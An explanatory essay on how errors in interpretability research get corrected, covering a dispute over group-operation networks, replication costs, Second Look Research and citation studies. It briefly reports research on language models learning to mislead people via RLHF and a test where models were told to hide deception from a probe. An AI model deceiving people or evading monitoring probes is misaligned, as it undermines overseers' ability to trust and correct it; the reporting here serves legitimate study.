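# Credit, incentives and venues for correcting interpretability research

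## What counts as a correction in interpretability research

Interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. A network is a long chain of arithmetic whose numbers are set by automated training, so its developers can read every number and still not know how the network arrives at an answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides explaining a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. By the paper's definition, researchers understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal.

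In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe two communities in interpretability research. One grew out of research on language processing. The other, which calls its work "mechanistic", began in computer vision and attracted many people concerned with AI safety. The two share most of their methods, and Saphra and Wiegreffe find that the newer community has repeated debates the older one had already held.

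Three tools recur in disputed results, and all of them work on activations, the numbers a network produces internally while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to test whether they carry certain information, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. In activation patching, researchers test whether an activation affects the output by replacing it with its value from a different input and measuring how much the output changes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name.

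### Five kinds of correction

A correction is any public work that shows a published claim to be wrong, overstated or narrower than stated. Its author may be a rival, a student or the person who made the claim. Corrections fall into five kinds:

- A coding error. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, studied a popular method for editing facts in language models, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), and traced the sudden collapse of edited models to code that did not match the method's own published equation.
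- A failed replication. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network as an earlier team and could not find the matrix multiplication that the earlier team had reported.
- A missing baseline, meaning a simpler method or a control against which to compare a result. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) returned to a paper from the same research programme, which had reported late layers as 7 to 15 times more fragile than early ones; after a control for the size of the activations, the ratio fell to about 2.
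- A result that holds but does not mean what its authors said. A probe may read a concept from a network's activations accurately although the network never uses it, a mismatch that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists among four basic ways in which interpretability claims fail.
- A reconciliation of rival claims. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that two conflicting accounts of the same small networks each described part of the mechanism.

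Replication means testing a claim with newly written code, new data or another model. Reproduction is the narrower test of rerunning the original code and data to see whether they give the same numbers. The distinction matters when an attempt fails. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025) found no official code listed in the article it was checking. It worked from a notebook in one author's repository, learned later that the repository's code was out of date, and filled the remaining gaps with assumptions. A mismatch under those conditions would be weak evidence against the original claim. A refutation argues that a claim is false, not merely incomplete, so it needs stronger evidence.

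### Why the errors are hard to see

Most claims about a network's internals cannot be checked against a known correct answer, because nobody wrote down the algorithm that training produced. Researchers can only test an explanation against further measurements of the same network, and a wrong explanation may fit those too.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain responses using a standard analysis. The paper reports a similar result with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. A simple probe on 300 film-review sentences still separated positive from negative better than a useless classifier, although the network had learned nothing. High probe accuracy is therefore unconvincing without a comparison to the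 same probe on a random network. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall the same problem in early probing studies, where random word representations seemed to hold more information than trained ones.

Causal experiments are a stricter test, but they can also mislead. Large networks contain redundant pathways, so a researcher may delete a part that matters and see no change because another part compensates. Several incompatible explanations can also fit the same behaviour equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deepest of its four problems because more data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. In activation patching, small decisions can greatly affect the results. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that changing the metric can reverse the ranking of a network's important components.

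Ordinary bugs are also hard to notice. On single edits, the faulty ROME code scored 89.3 on a combined measure out of 100 and the repaired code scored 92.2, a gap too small to raise suspicion. After 5,000 edits in a row, the scores were 57.5 and 80.2. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), fixing a defect with a modest numerical effect reversed the central conclusion. The people who produced the inflated fragility ratio missed the error through many re-readings, and a fresh audit caught it only after publication.

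### The dispute over group operations

In one dispute, careful researchers disagreed widely about how a network works, even though the setting was very favorable. A group, in mathematics, is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into an element of the set. One element changes nothing when combined with another, and every element has an inverse. The main example is S5, the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining means doing one reordering after another. Researchers train a network with a single hidden layer to take two elements, x and y, and output their combination, xy. The network scores every candidate z, and the highest-scoring candidate is its answer. Such networks reach perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, and the dispute is about how they do it.

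In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) answered with representation theory. A representation assigns each element x a matrix ρ(x) so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining elements, meaning ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). Irreducible representations are the building blocks that do not split into smaller ones. On this account, the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores each z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of ρ(xyz⁻¹). The trace is largest when z = xy, because the matrix is then the identity.

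They had four lines of evidence, drawn mainly from one network trained on S5:

- The traces of just two irreducible representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores.
- The same two representations made up nearly all of the network's input and output tables.
- A change of coordinates recovered the matrices ρ(xy) from the hidden layer almost exactly.
- Deleting the ρ(xy) component of the larger representation raised the loss, the measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while deleting what the account treats as noise did no harm.

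They then extended the analysis to seven groups and two network designs.

Stander and colleagues used the same design but got a different result. Combining each of the 24 reorderings in S5 that leave object 1 in place with one fixed further reordering gives another block of 24, such as those that send 1 to 5. Mathematicians call these blocks cosets. In 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6 (the reorderings of six objects), more than 99% of hidden neurons concentrated on cosets to some degree, most of them almost perfectly. A neuron's inputs from x and y each take one value per block, and the two cancel when xy lies in a particular block. The neuron therefore detects when xy lies outside that block. Twenty-five such neurons are enough to identify any element of S5.

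Some of their evidence came from intervening on the networks. Flipping the sign of both inputs changed nothing, while flipping only one reduced accuracy to zero. Replacing the network's ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, with the absolute value unexpectedly lowered the loss, which cosets explain and matrix multiplication does not predict. They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fits cosets equally well. On their account, a neuron that is constant on the right cosets will also concentrate on particular representations, and the scores follow the traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that xy and z share. They found no lookup tables or matrix multiplication, except for the simplest representation, which only records whether a reordering is odd or even.

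This disagreement was partly about what evidence shows that a network performs a particular computation. Chughtai and colleagues could read ρ(xy) off the hidden layer, but it could be readable there even if no step in the network multiplies matrices.

Wu and colleagues went back to the same task and found both observations true of every network they examined. Each neuron draws on a single irreducible representation and is also constant on cosets. Neither earlier team had worked out how the neurons combine. The missing piece was a finite set of vectors that the matrices only shuffle among themselves, which Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set; for the main representation of S5 it consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, b and b′, and together the neurons compute

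$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,b'} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}[a^{\top}(b-b')]$$

where a is a fixed vector. Roughly, it works like this. For the right answer the middle matrix is the identity, so the weight on each pair is the inner product of b and b′. That is largest when b = b′, and exactly those terms vanish, because the bracket is zero. For a wrong answer the matrix shuffles the vectors, large weights land on terms that do not vanish, and the minus sign makes them a penalty. The formula also cleared up a puzzle in the first paper, where networks had preferred one four-dimensional representation of S5 to another of the same size. The favourite needs 25 neurons and the other 100.

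To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for a given network faster than trying every input. Across 100 networks trained on S5, the coset program never guaranteed more than 0%. The ρ-set program guaranteed close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest, so Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of them. They also concede that a poor guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, since translating the explanation into a program may make the guarantee too low. They found stronger evidence against the second paper by repeating its interventions on a network for which the coset account cannot hold. The results still pointed to the coset account, although Stander and colleagues had been confident of their mechanism because of those interventions.

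Later theory fits the reconciliation fairly well. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) credit Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts, and their own construction has essentially the same structure. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation with a matrix of rank one, the simplest nonzero kind. However, their networks square their inputs, whereas the disputed networks use ReLU, and rank one alone does not make a neuron constant on cosets. The proof therefore supports the first paper's observation more directly than the second's.

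### Five measures for a venue

This dispute went well, and it still took twenty months from the first preprint to the third. Speed is one measure of a venue for corrections. It is usually measured by the correction lag, the time from a claim's publication to its first public correction, which was ten months in this case.

Independent review, a check by someone with no stake in the correction, also matters. The first two papers passed review at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and Wu and colleagues published theirs at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. Review did not stop two incompatible accounts from entering the literature, so it is only a filter.

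Corrections also differ in how permanent and easy to find they are. An archival venue is a journal or conference whose papers enter a permanent, indexed record and count as publications. Much criticism of interpretability work appears instead in forum posts, chat servers and private messages. Lan and colleagues, who propose a shared reviewing platform, describe this criticism as scattered and at risk of deletion. Even when a correction is permanently recorded, later authors may not take it into account. Seven months after the reconciliation appeared, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) still described the coset paper as "refuting" the first paper's claim to universality.

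Credit to the author for a correction can include a publication, citations and career advancement. Both later teams in the group dispute criticised earlier work, starting in their abstracts, but they also proposed a new mechanism. They could therefore earn credit for a discovery as well as a correction, whereas someone who finds only an error has less to submit.

The last measure is whether the criticised authors get a chance to reply. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for discussions throughout the project, and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]". That exchange depended on goodwill between the two teams, and venues differ in whether they provide a way to reply without it.

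## What a correction costs its author and what it does for a career

A researcher who finds an error in someone else's paper does not have to publish it. It takes less time to tell the authors privately, mention the problem on social media or move on to another project. A rough sum sets out the choice:

$$\text{payoff} = pV - L - C - qD$$

Here p is the chance of publishing the correction, and V is the publication's value to its author's career, partly through citations. L is the labour and C is the cost of computing. The last term is the chance q of offending a colleague or employer, multiplied by the damage D this would do.

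The table shows the calculation for a correction and for a new method that takes the same amount of work. All the numbers are invented, and one unit is the value of a week's work.

| Term | New method | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of publication, p | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Career value if published, V | 40 | 25 |
| Labour, L | 10 | 10 |
| Computing, C | 1 | 1 |
| Expected cost of offence, qD | 0 | 1 (a 10% chance of losing 10) |
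| Payoff | 20 − 11 = 9 | 10 − 12 = −2 |

With these numbers, the correction is not worth writing. Even if AI agents did all the work for free, its payoff would rise only to 8, and an ambitious researcher would still choose the new method.

The answer changes if most of the work is already done. Suppose the researcher found the error while trying to build on the paper, and has already spent seven of the ten weeks and the whole computing budget. Three weeks of checking and writing remain, so the net benefit of finishing the correction is 10 − 3 − 1 = 6. Searching for errors is less worthwhile than the table suggests, because most checks may find nothing publishable. If each check took two weeks and one in five led to a correction, the searcher would spend another eight weeks on failed checks for every success. Most corrections are therefore probably by-products of other projects.

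The sum also omits the benefit to others. A correction may save other groups months of work, but its author gets none of that time.

### Labour and computing

Zephaniah Roe, then a student at the University of Chicago, thought a junior researcher could find out how solid an AI safety paper was in only 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could check most of the important ones for about $200,000 a year. He gave these estimates in *zroe1's Shortform*, his thread on the forum LessWrong, where he also wrote that he and his colleagues were having trouble replicating several well-received papers.

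One team replied to Roe's estimate that its own attempt had taken far longer. Its members had wanted to build on a 2025 paper arguing that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, can teach the model to mislead those people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the paper's code. After fixing the bugs for one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. Roe answered that his estimate covered only setting up the code and getting a sense of how robust the findings were. Writing up the results, checking facts and corresponding with the authors would take more time.

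Second Look Research, the replication programme Roe later founded, planned for much more time per paper. It is part of the university's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab). According to XLab's job advertisement, *Second Look Program Lead*, seven fellows were to replicate and report on 10 to 15 papers in ten weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 190 to 280 hours per paper, excluding supervisors' time.

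Those figures are for AI safety papers in general. An example from interpretability is *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), which reimplemented well-known experiments on circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers believe does most of the computation for a particular task. They usually test a circuit by disabling the rest of the network, overwriting its activations, and measuring how much of the original performance remains, which they call the circuit's faithfulness.

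The most studied circuit is in GPT-2, an early language model. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John buys flowers for someone, the model should supply "Mary". The team that found the circuit compared the model's scores for the right and the wrong name:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 100 \times \frac{F_{\text{right}} - F_{\text{wrong}}}{M_{\text{right}} - M_{\text{wrong}}}$$

M stands for the whole model's scores and F for its scores with everything outside the circuit disabled. The team first averaged each difference over many sentences and got 87%.

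Miller and colleagues found that this number depends heavily on choices that look minor. Researchers can disable whole components or only the connections between them. They can overwrite an activation with an average or with its value from a different sentence, at every word or only at selected positions. Some combinations scored above 100%, and others scored below zero, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The combination closest to the original hypothesis had a median well over 100%. Averaging the percentages for each sentence also produced a substantially higher result than taking the percentage of the averages. Some single sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent, so a reasonable average can conceal a poor fit on many individual sentences.

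Miller and colleagues also studied tiny networks compiled from a known program, where the correct circuit should be beyond dispute. In earlier work, three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to miss part of it. Miller and colleagues noticed that the answer key was based on one way of disabling connections while the methods used another. When they made the two agree, and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. They concluded that no circuit is the best one for a task until researchers specify how they will test it. The correction shows that a figure such as 87% partly reflects the test, but it does not show that the GPT-2 circuit is wrong.

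Miller has since said that rerunning released code is usually easy, but that rewriting the experiments from scratch makes a researcher much more likely to notice bugs and poor design choices. He believes many AI safety papers contain important flaws like these that nobody ever notices. He also called reimplementation very time-consuming and often poorly rewarded, and said he did it mostly because he was building a software library anyway (AutoCircuit, which came out with the paper). Both his correction and the one by Chandna and colleagues were by-products of other projects.

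The cost of computing can also be a barrier. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, Roe's plan for Second Look, warns that even a minimal replication of the more ambitious papers could use thousands of dollars of computing. Interpretability has a further problem with access, because outsiders cannot read the activations of a company's closed model. They can only repeat the experiment on an open model, and if it fails there, the original claim may still be true of the closed one.

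### Publication and credit

One paper reported that a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers during training, beat the standard one. Keller Jordan, a machine learning researcher, found that the standard optimiser had been badly tuned, but he left the finding on Twitter and decided not to publish it. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a conference track for critiques, reports that he said publicly that the research community would not value a publication on the point. He had already done most of the work and still judged V too low to justify the rest.

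A correction may also be less likely to be published. Schaeffer and colleagues write that reviewers are often indifferent to the criticised paper and so find a correction uninteresting. Less often, a reviewer has ties to the criticised work and opposes the correction. One critic submitted to Transactions on Machine Learning Research, which invites reproducibility studies, and still had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers. These cases come from machine learning at large, and Schaeffer and colleagues chose them to argue for their track. They acknowledge relying partly on anecdote and personal experience because peer-reviewed evidence is scarce.

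Interpretability researchers can improve their odds by making the replication part of a new study, as both later teams did in the dispute over group operations. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) did the same in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, which builds on a 2025 paper by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Lindsey planted artificial "thoughts" in the activations of Claude models and found that the models could sometimes detect them. Lederman and Mahowald first replicated this extensively in large open models. They then argued that two separate mechanisms produce the effect, and they named their paper after this result.

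Philosophers of science attribute the low value of checking to the priority rule, which gives credit for a finding to whoever publishes it first and little or nothing to those who come later. Some philosophers had defended the rule because it spreads researchers efficiently over different problems. Felipe Romero objected in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that they assumed published findings replicate, while the rule discourages researchers from checking. A refutation can earn some priority because it is new, but a successful replication cannot, and researchers don't know before starting which one they will get.

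Remco Heesen's *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable* (2018) models the scientists who make the original claims. In the model, a rational scientist who wants credit trades some reproducibility for speed and impact. If that is right, the same rewards produce more errors and leave fewer people to correct them. Both arguments are about science in general, so they predict the direction of the effect in interpretability but not its size.

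### The risk of giving offence

Roe did not name the papers he had in mind. He wrote that one was mostly false and owed its good statistics to a very specific evaluation setup. He thought naming it without a detailed explanation would be in bad taste, and he did not have the ten or so hours a fair explanation would take. A commenter complained that without examples the post was impossible to tell apart from noise. Roe later wrote that senior safety researchers, including Anthropic employees, had told him, mostly in private, that they worried about work that does not replicate.

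A correction can damage the criticised authors' reputations, so a critic can expect some resentment. When the RLHF correction appeared on LessWrong as *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an author of the original paper defended his setup as realistic. One reader was unconvinced and said he would be more cautious with the author's other papers.

Authors also seem to take questions well. In Roe's thread, a researcher who regularly tries to run other people's code said that authors were typically glad of the interest. Most answered within two weeks, and junior authors were often willing to spend hours on a call going through the files line by line. However, these were private enquiries, and a public refutation is much less friendly.

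The critic may also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a refutation whose authors later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Another commenter in Roe's thread warned against confusing misleading papers with fragile ones, whose results are basically sound but depend on details that nobody wrote down. Junior researchers are especially vulnerable. Schaeffer and colleagues write from experience that junior researchers who cannot reproduce a famous laboratory's result may be blamed by others and come to doubt themselves.

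A young interpretability researcher who corrects a paper may also be criticising a future employer. Anthropic, which publishes some of the field's most prominent results, reports that over 35% of past participants in its research fellowship later joined it full-time. Nothing suggests that it punishes criticism. It has published outside commentaries on its own research, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and one of them includes Neel Nanda's independent replication of some of the findings on an open model. Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind and risks little by disagreeing with Anthropic, but an applicant for a first job risks more. There are no figures on how often people lose a job, or fail to get one, because of criticism.

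### What employers and fellowships look for

Employers and fellowship programs in the field write little about replications when they describe what they want in applicants. For its fellowship, Anthropic puts the ability to carry out research above credentials and does not require published papers. An applicant could therefore offer a good replication as evidence of skill, but it may not count as much as an original result.

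Other programmes measure their success in publications. MATS, a 12-week programme that trains researchers in interpretability and other areas of AI safety, advertises more than 150 papers with over 7,800 citations. CBAI, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, tells applicants that they can build credentials through research papers, blog posts or demonstrations, and lists conference acceptances among its past fellows' achievements. A correction could be a paper, a blog post or a demonstration, but it would still compete with new results for conference places.

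The contrast is plainest at XLab, which ran two fellowships in summer 2026. Roe's *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* describes one for original research and one for replications. Original research fellows choose their own question and produce a substantial written work, as practice for leading a research programme. They get a $10,000 stipend, plus $4,000 for computing if their project is technical. Replication fellows work on papers that Second Look has picked.

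Replications are of some use to beginners. *Intentional Control of Internal States in Gemma 3 27B*, the final project of a training course, repeated another of Lindsey's experiments and found the same effect at a smaller strength. A careful replication shows that someone without a publication record is competent. An established researcher could write another paper in the same weeks, so replication tends to become work for students.

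### Second Look Research

Commenters on Roe's LessWrong complaint said they intended, under certain conditions, to fund replication work. One expected to give at least $100,000 in the first year to an organisation that replicated important safety papers. Another, who helps run the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, was confident that such a group could easily raise money there and would personally allocate at least $50,000. External research grants eventually paid for a pilot, which ran from 15 June to 22 August 2026.

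Roe's plan sets out five criteria for choosing papers:

- how much the paper shapes discussion of AI safety, including policy and the practice of leading companies;
- how much other important research depends on it;
- how likely it seems to fail or not to generalise;
- how much time and money the replication would take;
- how recent it is, since a check within weeks of publication can still influence follow-up work.

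The team then writes its own implementation, following the paper as closely as it can, and checks whether it gets the same results. Next it looks for weaknesses that the original numbers would not show. An effect may disappear under a statistical test or exist only in one family of models. The authors may have left out a baseline or implemented it badly, and their code may have limitations that the paper doesn't mention. If the replication fails, the team asks the authors for help. If it still cannot find the reason, it publishes what it tried without drawing conclusions about what the failure implies. If the two sides cannot agree, the team attaches the authors' comment to its report.

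Roe thinks influential papers that are straightforwardly wrong are rare, and he expects most replications to find that everything works apart from a few very minor issues. He also warns that a team assigned to find bad papers will judge papers bad whether or not they are.

At least two of the published replications concern interpretability. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs*, by a Second Look team, replicates the same Lindsey experiment as the training-course project. Lindsey had asked Claude models to write out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word, and measured how strongly the word's concept showed up in their activations. It was stronger when he told the model to think about the word. The team found the same effect in all 14 open models it tried, which ranged from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).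 It also used a stricter baseline, comparing the result with the readings for unrelated concepts, whereas Lindsey mainly compared his with zero.

The effect showed no clear trend with model size. Since even the smallest models had it, the team doubts that it involves metacognition, a model's awareness of its own thinking. They favour a simpler explanation that Lindsey had already suggested, that the instruction merely marks certain words as worth attention. This would narrow the claim without refuting it, and the team concedes that only a study of the mechanism could settle this. In another test, two of the models were told to hide deception from a probe and could not.

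The other replication checked *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025). They argue that attackers can make a network err with small changes to its input by exploiting superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Second Look confirmed all three of the paper's main claims about small artificial networks: attacks follow the direction that theory predicts, networks become more vulnerable as superposition increases, and attacks carry over between networks with similar internal geometry.

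Some of the numbers differed considerably. In one setting with twice as many features as dimensions, the paper reported that the network classified 87.2% of inputs correctly under attack. The paper's released code gave 97.0%, and the new implementation gave 70.5%. Second Look attributed its lower figure to a stronger attack, which the paper describes but the released code omits. The main conclusion still held, but anyone relying on the 87.2% figure would have thought the network safer than it was.

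The original study was retitled *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* and became a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The replication is a forum post. Its authors had a fellowship while they wrote it, but they did not get a conference paper from it.

Some readers of Roe's plan doubted that the field needed such a team. One asked for a safety paper from the last five years whose early replication would have saved a significant amount of research. Roe named a paper by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on training models to avoid high-stakes failures, whose authors had admitted that parts of their write-up were misleading. He also argued that successful replications are useful because researchers learn from them what they can build on. Others suggested that AI companies already test the methods they adopt, and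 that any result important enough will attract critics anyway. Roe replied that the public never sees internal checks, and that a lot of other work may already depend on a result by the time it is that important. His answers are reasonable, but one example is not much evidence that early replications would save much effort.

After the summer, the team planned to rerun its finished replications on new models, with one part-time undergraduate and up to about $5,000 of computing per paper. It said nobody else does this because the work is unlikely to become a full publication, so the best researchers have better things to do. It had also found that writing up a replication can take longer than the engineering.

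### Bounties or salaried teams

Several people urged Roe to offer bounties and let the community do the work. In his own thread, Ben Pace, another LessWrong user, offered a $500 bounty for a replication of the unnamed paper, half for a good-faith attempt and half if a third party agreed that the paper did not replicate. Pace invited others to add money.

At Roe's estimate of 10 to 25 hours, $500 is $20 to $50 an hour, decent pay for a student. At the 190 to 280 hours that Second Look planned per paper, it is less than $3 an hour. Roe rejected bounties for the larger replications because the computing bill alone would make them hard to organise. Pace's terms also paid twice as much for a failure as for a success. This ensured that the replicator was paid either way, but it still gave them a financial interest in the paper being wrong.

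A salary removes that interest, at least for the individual. Romero made this argument in *Who Should Do Replication Labor?* (2018), where he proposed a separate profession of researchers who confirm findings and whose careers do not depend on how the checks turn out. He also wanted the work to be systematic and sustainable. Second Look is close to systematic, and its permanent code base helps because rerunning a finished replication takes few resources. Its sustainability is less secure. XLab advertised the programme lead's job at $72,000 to $85,000 a year for about 12 months, and made the lead partly responsible for raising the money to continue. This gives the team its own reason to produce findings that impress funders.

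Salaried teams also decide what gets checked. Second Look deliberately favours papers that look vulnerable, which is a good use of a small budget but means that its failure rate cannot be used to estimate how much of the literature is wrong. Clearer Thinking's *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* (2026) describes a standing project that picks recent papers at random, which makes such an estimate possible. Roe has considered letting the community vote on which papers to check. Voting would make the choice depend less on the team's own suspicions, but it would probably favour famous papers.

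Bounties still seem useful for small, well-defined checks, such as whether a result holds on a second model, as long as they pay the same for either outcome. The case for salaries is stronger for larger replications, because someone has to pay for the computing and deal with the original authors for months. Neither arrangement gives the replicator much that counts on an academic CV. Economists and political scientists have tried to address this with Replication Games, which *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, 2026) describes as events where teams of one to seven people check published studies. The results went into a joint paper in *Nature*, and its author list was placed in the supplement because of its length.

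## Whether corrections are cited as much as the claims they correct

Universities often look at citation counts when they decide whom to promote, so a correction does more for its author's career if other researchers cite it. Research on errors and citations deals with three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Do papers whose findings replicate get more citations than papers whose findings do not?
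- Does a paper get fewer citations after someone fails to replicate it?
- How many citations does the correction itself get?

Researchers could stop citing a discredited paper without citing the study that discredited it, or they could keep citing both. Only citations of the correction reward the critic, while citations of the original paper bear on whether being wrong has any consequences for its authors.

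Nearly all the measurements of how often corrections are cited come from psychology and economics. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024), a survey of research on reproducibility in machine learning, found that very few papers had studied incentives for rigour.

### Papers that replicate and papers that do not

The best-known study, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021), examined 80 papers whose experiments had been repeated by three large projects. The papers came from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, and they gained almost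 16 more each year. The paper's phrase "16 times more per year" refers to this difference of 16 citations, not a sixteenfold gap.

Before the replications, experts bet on the outcomes, and their bets were fairly accurate. The papers they doubted also had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy therefore suspect that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results. They could not test this, partly because they had no data on rejected papers.

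The citation gap between replicable and non-replicable papers may not exist in psychology. *Are studies that replicate cited more?* (2019), a researcher's blog post, compared 99 papers from the psychology project and found a difference of less than 1%, but the data would fit anything from about a third fewer citations for replicable papers to about 50% more. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that the gap in psychology alone is small and not significant.

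Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed the data and found no sign that papers that failed to replicate were cited more. His first attempts gave inconsistent results. Whether a paper replicated made no difference in Google Scholar's citation counts, but replicable papers had a clear advantage in Semantic Scholar's, even though the two indexes largely agree on individual papers.

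The disagreement with Serra-Garcia and Gneezy is probably due in part to the sample. Raff had 139 papers and could not work out how they had arrived at 80. Their paper gives the breakdown: 18 papers from economics, 21 from *Nature* and *Science*, and 41 of the 100 in the psychology project, because experts had bet on only those 41. Including all 100 would bring the total to 139, so Raff seems to have added 59 papers from a field where the gap is small. This can't be the whole explanation, since Serra-Garcia and Gneezy got similar results when they included nearly all the psychology papers.

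The statistical models also differ. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used Poisson regression, a common model for counts, which assumes that the variance (a measure of spread) equals the mean. In their data the mean was 438 citations and the variance was 504,639. With so much spread, a few hugely popular papers can make a chance difference look reliable. Raff preferred a negative binomial model, where the variance is

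$$\mu + \frac{\mu^2}{\phi}$$

Here μ is the mean, and a small φ allows extreme spread. His objection is weaker than it looks from those two numbers, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy calculated the margins of error for their main comparison with a method that tolerates extra spread.

Raff mostly blamed the pooling of fields with different citation habits. Suppose every psychology paper had 100 citations and every paper in *Nature* or *Science* had 500, whether or not it replicated. In the real projects, about 39 of 100 psychology studies replicated, as did 13 of the 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. The papers that replicated would then average (39 × 100 + 13 × 500) / 52 = 200 citations, and the others (61 × 100 + 8 × 500) / 69 ≈ 146. Replicable papers would seem to have a 37% advantage only because a larger share of them came from *Nature* and *Science*.

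Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had avoided this particular mistake by giving each project its own average. But they still summarised all three projects with a single effect. Raff's final model estimates a separate effect for each field:

$$\log \mu_i = b_f + \beta_f r_i$$

In this formula, μ is the starting citation rate of paper i, b is the usual level in its field f, and r is 1 if the paper replicated and 0 if it did not. A β of 0.1 means that replicable papers in that field get about 10% more citations. The model is hierarchical, so it treats the β values of different fields as related, and the estimate for a field with few papers draws partly on data from the others. It also lets each paper's citation rate rise or fall over ten years.

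With this model, replication had no clear relationship to citations in psychology, economics or social science, whichever index Raff used. When he added medical papers, the replicable ones had more citations. The model also fitted the data far better than his pooled versions. His analysis gives good reason to doubt that unreliable papers generally get more citations, but it does not show that psychologists or economists cite reliable ones more.

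Raff then turned to machine learning, using data from his earlier paper *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), for which he had tried to reproduce published results without using the original code. The papers he reproduced had higher citation rates. This is the closest measurement there is to interpretability research, and it is the opposite of what Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found.

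This evidence comes only from Raff's own attempts to reproduce papers, many of which he chose because they interested him. A failure could mean that the paper was wrong or badly written, or that Raff lacked some specialist knowledge. He withheld the titles at first, partly because he feared that readers would take "not reproducible by this author" to mean "not reproducible". He still received many emails about the project, some of them heated. When he released the citation data, he added noise to make the papers harder to identify, which also makes his verdicts harder to check. The direction of causation is also unclear. A method that is easy to rebuild may attract users who cite it, but a popular method may be easier to rebuild because many people have explained it.

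Papers with public code also tend to be cited more. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) found that papers with official code averaged more than twice as many citations as papers without it at five major machine learning and computer vision conferences from 2021 to 2025. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) found a similar correlation between citations and reproducible practices in healthcare AI. Both results suggest that openness increases citations, or at least doesn't reduce them. Neither study measured whether the papers were right, and as Raff notes, released code can also contain methodological flaws.

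### Citations after a failed replication

In psychology, a failed replication seems to reduce citations of the original paper only slightly. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, Von Hippel (2022) followed 98 articles from 2008 whose replications came out in 2015. Compared with a successful replication, a failed one lowered the original's citations by 5% to 9%, which he could not distinguish from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original also cited its replication.

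Many psychologists may not have known which studies had failed to replicate, because the project published its replications together and drew attention to the overall failure rate. *Are studies that replicate cited more?* points out that the original authors would have known. Yet there was no significant difference between failed and successful studies in how often the authors cited their own work.

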